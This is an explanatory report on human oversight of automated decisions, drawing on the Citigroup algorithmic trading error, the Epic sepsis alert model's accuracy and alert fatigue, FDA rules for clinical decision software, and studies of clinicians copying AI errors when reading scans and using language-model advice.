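The PRA found breaches from April 2018 to May 2022 and considered them worse because Citigroup had received so many warnings. From 2018, the PRA raised concerns about the firm's controls on recording trades. In 2019, it found substantial weaknesses across the firm's controls. The following August, it wrote to firms generally about the importance of automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades. That November, it told Citigroup that it had too few preventive controls, including pre-trade checks, and the firm still fell short a year later.

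Citigroup's own auditors reached similar conclusions. In August 2020, they reported that nobody monitored overrides and warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. In November 2020, they tested 31 controls on the Delta 1 business and judged only 61% of them effective. Twenty-eight of the controls were manual and only three were automated.

Smaller incidents had exposed related problems. One, in November 2020, involved a software update that had wrongly applied price limits to trades on the bank's own account. PTE displayed a warning, but the trader closed it, and the mistake came to light only because the trades were taking so long. The loss was minor. In May 2021, CitiSmart's order router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock, more than a million in total, before Citigroup stopped it. A software bug had switched off the block on duplicate orders four months earlier.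 Monitoring staff saw nothing because the same block would have alerted them, and the exchange had to tell Citigroup.

Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified during those four years and kept the PRA informed. But despite the audits and plans for improvement, it had not introduced in London a limit that New York had used for nine years.

### Breaches and fines

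The FCA found that Citigroup had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, lacked adequate risk management systems, and broken the rule requiring algorithmic traders to prevent erroneous orders. It criticised the missing and badly set hard blocks, the design of the pop-up and the monitoring on the day. The PRA found breaches of three of its general rules and of its rules on algorithmic trading, including one on testing. Citigroup had tested its systems separately but never followed an order through all of them, so it had not tested what would happen in later systems if a trader wrongly overrode a soft block. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

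The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined Citigroup's German company a further €12,975,000 (BaFin, 2024). That company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024).

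Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* quotes a Citigroup statement that the matter arose from "an individual error". The PRA agreed that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause but concluded that the firm's controls should have stopped it. The British notices do not name the trader, and all three fines were against companies, whereas the penalty in the Tempe case was against the operator.

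### What a hard block costs

Within two weeks, Citigroup lowered the hard limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price-movement threshold to 5%, and introduced a $4 billion hard limit on the total value of a basket in London. It also began blocking any order for more than 95% of a stock's usual daily volume, a limit it had already applied to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

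Both regulators concluded that the limit on total value would have stopped the whole order, and the FCA concluded the same of the limit on daily volume. They are probably right, but the notices give too little attention to the missing price data. The soft limit on total value was triggered that morning but could not display a figure, whereas the confirmation screen could. A hard limit has to use a figure that remains available when a price feed fails, or stop any order whose value it cannot calculate.

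A $4 billion limit also leaves a lot of room for error, since a $58 million sale could grow to almost 69 times its intended size without reaching it. The other limits would catch some of those mistakes, but catching the rest would depend on the trader reading the warnings. Neither notice lists a redesigned pop-up among Citigroup's changes. Forcing traders to scroll to the end, which PTE did not do, would probably achieve little, since people can scroll without reading. It would be better to put the total value first and show the hard blocks separately.

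Large orders are often legitimate, so firms do not set every hard limit low. In May 2018, a client was moving a shareholding from another bank to Citigroup, and the transfer required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares with no limit on price, reached the closing auction in time. The second part did not, and nobody saw the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed the share price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

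The block started this chain of events, but staff then had to improvise against a deadline, with a monitoring tool that did not link the purchase to the sale. Citigroup responded by making CitiSmart check and stay within each exchange's limits. But dividing large orders creates a different risk, because a limit on each piece does not restrict the total. In 2022, each of 291 orders was within the $2 billion limit, and together they added up to $196 billion.

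The choice between a hard block and a soft one depends on how often an order above the limit is a mistake. Let $p$ be that share, $d$ the share of mistakes that the trader catches when warned, $L$ the loss from a mistake that goes through, and $D$ the cost of stopping a legitimate order. If traders never cancel a good order because of a warning, a hard block is cheaper when

$$p(1-d)L > (1-p)D.$$

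Citigroup's two losses give a rough illustration, with $L$ at $48 million and $D$ at $2.7 million. If traders catch half their mistakes, the hard block is better once about 10% of the orders it stops are mistakes. If they catch 90%, the threshold rises to 36%. Two incidents cannot establish typical costs, and most blocked orders would presumably cost far less than $2.7 million to sort out, which would favour hard blocks more.

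A hard block is clearly right for a basket above $4 billion on a desk that meant to sell $58 million. At $100 million, where PTE set its soft limit, most orders may be legitimate, and a trader who has just spoken to the client has information that the software lacks. A dismissible warning is better there, provided that it appears rarely enough for people to read it and the loss from an error is tolerable. The same applies to approval prompts on AI agents. For orders between those two sizes, a firm can require a second person's approval. The PRA defines a hard block as one that "individual traders" cannot override, which allows someone else to release a legitimate order.

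Traders should not control their own limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum order value in another system about 985 times without the required approval, not knowing they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but nobody had checked those either. A temporary increase should also have an expiry date, which would have ended the 15% threshold long before May 2022.

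European regulators have since examined these controls more widely. After the May 2022 crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gathered evidence from a sample of firms and announced a coordinated check with national regulators (ESMA, 2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), most firms had built controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA then issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under that guidance, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten specialist trading firms it examined,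 but at some it was unclear who was responsible for them.

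## The Epic sepsis model and alert fatigue in hospitals

Citigroup had no count of how often its traders were right to dismiss the pop-up. Hospitals have better figures for their own warnings, especially for sepsis alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). But the early signs have many other possible causes, and doctors often cannot be sure who had sepsis until afterwards.

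In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from the record of each adult in the emergency department or on a ward. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record and converts the total into a probability. When a score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. They can then examine the patient and order a blood culture, a lactate test (high lactate suggests that organs are short of oxygen) or antibiotics. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, says the model is meant to help clinicians who look after several patients at once and may not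 see a pattern developing.

The clinician is the human in the loop, because the software issues alerts but does not treat patients. If staff ignore an alert, the patient is no better off than without the model.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied it to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. This definition gave 2,552 cases, or 7% of stays.

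The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's information sheet.

At a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis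 Prediction Model*.

Much of the gap between the two sets of AUC figures came from timing. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which it can do partly by picking up signs that they already suspect it. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

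University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of this problem in 77,000 adults at the same hospital. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole stay but only 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A correct alert may therefore add nothing to what the doctor already suspects.

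Assessing eight patients to find one case of sepsis, which often kills, could be worth the time if staff would otherwise have missed it. But only 183 of the 843 cases that the Michigan alerts caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each one in which the alert could have changed the treatment.

### Why most alerts are false

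Even a much better model would have produced mostly false alerts at Michigan, because so few patients had sepsis. Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged a third of those, or 22, and 17% of the other 934, or 159, so 22 of its 181 alerts were correct.

In general, let $p$ be the share of patients who have the condition, $s$ the share of those patients who trigger an alert (the model's sensitivity), and $a$ the share of all other patients who trigger one (its false-alarm rate). The positive predictive value, PPV, is then

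$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + a\,(1-p)}.$$

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s}{a}.$$

Before an alert, the odds that a Michigan patient had sepsis were about 1 to 14. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Because the first rate was just under twice the second, an alert raised the odds only to about 1 to 7. For half of the alerts to be right, the first rate would have to be 14 times the second. A model that flagged every case would need a false-alarm rate of 7% or less, and one that flagged a third of cases would need a rate of about 2.3%.

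Rarity also explains why the workload rises from eight assessments to 109. Far fewer patients will develop sepsis in the next four hours than at some point during their stay, so $p$ is much smaller for the shorter period. An alert is therefore least likely to be correct when staff use it to decide whether to act now.

The burden also depends heavily on repeat alerts for the same patient. At the Michigan threshold, the model would have flagged roughly 22 new patients a day across the hospital, 19 of them without sepsis. A hospital could probably cope with one alert for each, but the software recalculates each patient's score 96 times a day, and without some limit on repeats the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly.

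### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration with a threshold too low for alerts to doctors and nurses. Epic also said the model had helped save thousands of lives and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, a South Carolina hospital system, in which using the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports another argument, based on the same 183 patients, that the model would probably have found people whom staff might have missed.

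Epic's argument about the threshold is only partly right. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. It also would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Epic made the opposite point when a later study found the alerts slow. According to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said that the researchers had used a higher threshold than most of its customers and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both replies are true of the settings they describe, but a hospital has to choose one threshold and accept either more false alarms or later alerts.

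The 2021 figures no longer describe Epic's current product. In 2022 the company released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

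Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, and new colleagues evaluated the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, and found an AUC of 0.89 using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

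| Evaluation | Version | Cases caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were right | Patients assessed per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 33% | 17% | 12% | 8 |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 60% | 4–17% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 82% | 19% | 11% | 9 |

The rows use different definitions of sepsis and different thresholds, so they are only roughly comparable. In the second row, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. A hospital can use a more accurate model to reduce false alarms or to catch more patients, and the settings in the last row favour catching more patients. At those settings, the Boston hospitals together would have flagged about 250 encounters a day.

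Differences between the four systems also show how prevalence affects the accuracy of alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a false-alarm rate of 4%, a third of the rate at Oregon Health & Science University. But only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% of Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

A hospital cannot safely copy another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The software also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. Staff had no usable score for those patients before sepsis began, so a nurse would have been wrong to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

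Both studies have weaknesses that make the new version look better. Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. Where alerts are live, an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a case the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live. The Boston test avoided the problem because clinicians never saw the scores, but two-thirds of its encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, most of whom were presumably easy to tell from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Neither study examined whether the alerts save lives.

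Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. In their simulation, suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, but they note that this cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate. They also suggest that a bedside nurse sort out the false positives, or that staff do so in a team meeting. That may protect doctors from fatigue, but someone still has to review every false alert.

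### Do staff respond?

The Michigan researchers wrote in 2021 that the model created a large burden of alert fatigue, but they had counted alerts without measuring how staff reacted. Figures on reactions are scarcer. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model's failings. A member of the sepsis committee at Saint Louis University Hospital told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that staff there responded to about 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within half an hour.

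Johns Hopkins researchers reported a much higher rate in 2022 for their own system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Over two years at five hospitals, it generated 31,591 alerts from 469,419 encounters. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

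These response rates measure different things. A nurse can acknowledge an alert without thinking about it, or check on the patient without acknowledging it. TREWS has a page where clinicians record their evaluation, so it captures more of their responses. Clinicians also saw the TREWS alert before deciding whether the patient had sepsis, and automation bias may have led them to confirm some cases they would otherwise have doubted.

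Even so, clinicians might reasonably pay more attention to TREWS, because its alerts were rarer, at about 7% of encounters, and more often right. Its developers had adjusted the software to allow for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. At one hospital, on clinicians' advice, they also made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Waiting makes an alert more believable but gives staff less warning. The 2026 commentary credits much of TREWS's success to nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but adds that the two systems also differ in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support. No study has separated these causes.

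Among patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier.

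But the researchers did not randomly choose which alerts would get a prompt response. Suppose that 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have confusing symptoms, that 10% of the first group and 20% of the second will die, and that a prompt response makes no difference. If clinicians respond promptly to 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones, then 16 of those 120 patients die, or 13.3%. Of the other 80 patients, 14 die, or 17.5%. A prompt response that has no effect would therefore appear to cut mortality by about four percentage points.

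Staffing could have a similar effect, since a ward with time to answer alerts also has time to care for patients in other ways. If clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, however, the comparison could understate the benefit of a prompt response. Researchers can adjust for differences in the medical record, but the record omits some of what nurses notice at the bedside. The comparison also leaves out hospitals without TREWS. It supports the view that a prompt response to an alert is associated with better survival, but it does not show how many lives the alerts themselves saved.

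A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning alerts at random. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, though it comes from a single centre and a different system. Only three of the 11 studies in that review examined what happened to patients as well as how accurate the predictions were.

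### When software escapes regulation as a device

US law treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason not to regulate it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the medical device rules, which can require review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

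To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

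For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended users, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. Software that uses published guidelines to suggest treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it provides all this and the clinician has enough time and training to use it.

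Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly. A tool that predicts long-term risk of heart disease can therefore go unregulated, while one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, as Epic's model does.

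Critics disagree about how much the FDA's new guidance changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, takes a similar view and worries about the consequences, because the quality of explanations will vary and automation bias is real. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by contrast, calls the updates incremental. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also from a law firm, points out that the FDA has merely moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. It also complains that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time critical" and says little about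 AI.

Both readings are right, but about different products. Almost nothing has changed for urgent alerts. For less urgent tools, developers have more freedom, because the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Since such software no longer has to offer alternatives, the clinician's review becomes more important.

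A developer can meet the fourth criterion without showing that clinicians actually review anything, because the criterion concerns what the software enables them to do. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test this with users. It also treats lack of time mainly as a matter of urgency, but a nurse can run out of time because there are too many alerts. The criteria set no minimum share of correct recommendations, so a non-urgent tool that explained each recommendation clearly could qualify for the exemption even if seven in eight were wrong. The law does let the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

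## Copied errors and skill loss among clinicians who read images with AI

Hospital staff often ignore sepsis alerts, but clinicians who read scans with AI can make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer. The AI marks suspicious areas on an image or suggests a diagnosis, and the clinician makes the decision. Researchers can test this kind of review more directly than most, because they can plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many the clinicians catch.

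### Reading with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

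*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment of the same type. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans that should have been rated clear, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Experiment | Condition | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
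|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| | Suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated clear | No AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| | AI marked a false aneurysm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the least experienced readers did worst when the AI was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were not misled at all by the false aneurysms, though each figure in the aneurysm study is based on only 30 readings. Experience helped much less with the mammograms, where even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the AI was wrong.

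The mammography figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is also very high. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misread without one. Better evidence of copying is that inexperienced radiologists followed the AI further when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

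*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from England's public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers (the share they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

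The readers also saw 14 cases without cancer in which the AI had marked something. With AI, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, whereas copying the AI's errors would have led them to recall more healthy women for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the AI's low scores for the three areas (35, 35 and 10 out of 100) reassured them.

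The readers may instead simply have called back fewer women in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity with or without AI, and the design cannot rule this out because everyone read without AI first. Eye-tracking modestly supports the idea that the AI changed how readers looked. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. The researchers described the work as a pilot study.

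### Which errors does the AI cause?

A clinician who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice may not have copied it, since both can misread a difficult scan. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule excludes mistakes that differ from the AI's, but it still includes readers who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI.

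Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital ran a crossover study in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee MRI scans both with and without AI. Some of the scans showed a torn anterior cruciate ligament. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would start with AI, to balance out the effect of practice, and left 14 days between rounds. The study produced 8,000 pairs of readings, which fall into eight groups.

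| AI's diagnosis | Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 79.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Right (corrected) | 10.4% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.3% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (misled) | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

Clinicians made 290 mistakes when using AI. In 132 of them (45.5%), the clinician had been right without AI and switched to the AI's wrong answer. In roughly another 100, the clinician had already been wrong without AI and the AI was wrong too, so it failed to help but did not cause the error. Anyone who simply counted mistakes made after wrong advice would have attributed both groups to the AI.

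Even 132 may slightly overstate the number of copied errors. People change their minds between two readings of the same scan for other reasons, such as tiredness. The seventh row of the table counts cases where clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, so copying can't explain those changes. Clinicians had been right without AI in about 560 of the pairs where the AI was wrong. If 5% of those answers would have changed anyway, that would explain 28 of the 132. To measure this, researchers would need to have clinicians read the scans twice without AI.

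The AI still did far more good than harm. Clinicians corrected 833 errors with its help, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The least specialised group gained most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the experts went from 96.5% to 98.2%. The non-specialists were also the most easily influenced, for better or worse, and their odds of being influenced were 4.73 times those of the experts. Two of the researchers worked for the company that developed the system with the hospital, but the harm they report does not make the system look good. The setting was also artificial, since clinicians looked for only one injury and spent about 9 seconds on each scan with AI.

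The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. A hospital therefore cannot find out by asking its staff how often they copy the AI's errors.

### Language models

Large language models give written diagnoses, and their fluent explanations may make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

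The physicians given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given only correct advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That figure averages all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. The difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. Every participant had received training, so the trial can't show whether training helps.

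Other experiments do include a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to below that baseline.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that tested whether software could distinguish the notes of doctors who had used a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. The software did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But a doctor can adopt one wrong diagnosis without writing noticeably different notes, and the trial did not deliberately introduce errors, so it could not measure how many errors doctors would catch.

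### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a breast screening trial in Sweden. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms.

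Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include those that screening missed. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to results published in *The Lancet* in early 2026. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial met its original goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It does not prove that AI lowers the rate, since the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

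MASAI does not contradict the laboratory studies, because it tested a whole way of working with a system that made errors at its natural rate. Let $m$ be the share of cancers that the AI misses, $l$ the fall in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and $g$ the rise in their sensitivity on the others. Readers find more cancers with AI when

$$(1-m)\,g > m\,l.$$

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so $m$ was 0.35 and $l$ was 0.32. To break even, the AI would have needed to raise sensitivity on the other cancers by more than 17 percentage points. With the same $l$ but an AI that missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough, because there would be fewer errors to copy.

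The workflow also mattered. MASAI used the scores to decide which scans needed a second radiologist, so the AI did more than advise a reader who would have looked at the scan anyway. The danger is that a cancer with a low score goes to a single radiologist, who can see that the score is low. If that had caused many missed cancers, the number of interval cancers should have risen, unless gains elsewhere hid the increase. The trial cannot show how much of its benefit came from the scores, the marks or the distribution of readings, so a hospital that adopts only one of these cannot assume it will get the same result.

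In a laboratory test of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists told the cancer cases from the others better with AI than without it.

### Is the pair better than either alone?

Hospitals usually ask whether AI helps their clinicians. A stricter test is whether a clinician and the AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. Gaube and colleagues call this result synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined synergy in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields.

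On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Adding AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the AI's performance worse when the AI was better. Pairs also tended to lose performance on decision tasks and gain it on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, although far fewer experiments had tested creation.

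This pattern makes sense, because a person who is less accurate than the AI can improve on its answers only by knowing when to overrule it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an example in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

The knee study is an exception. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians alone 87%, but clinicians using the AI were right 96% of the time. Even the non-specialists went from 79% without the AI to 95.5% with it. Clinicians who had been wrong almost always accepted the AI's correct answer, and those who had been right kept their answer about three times in four when the AI was wrong. A hospital therefore can't tell from an average of 106 experiments whether its own team should review a particular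 system, and needs to test the two together.

Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose the odds of disease start out even, and a radiologist's reading and the AI's would each raise them to 4 to 1 on its own. If the two readings were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1. But both come from the same image, and the same shadow may have misled both, so the true odds are lower. A radiologist can therefore undervalue the AI in general and still be too confident when it agrees.

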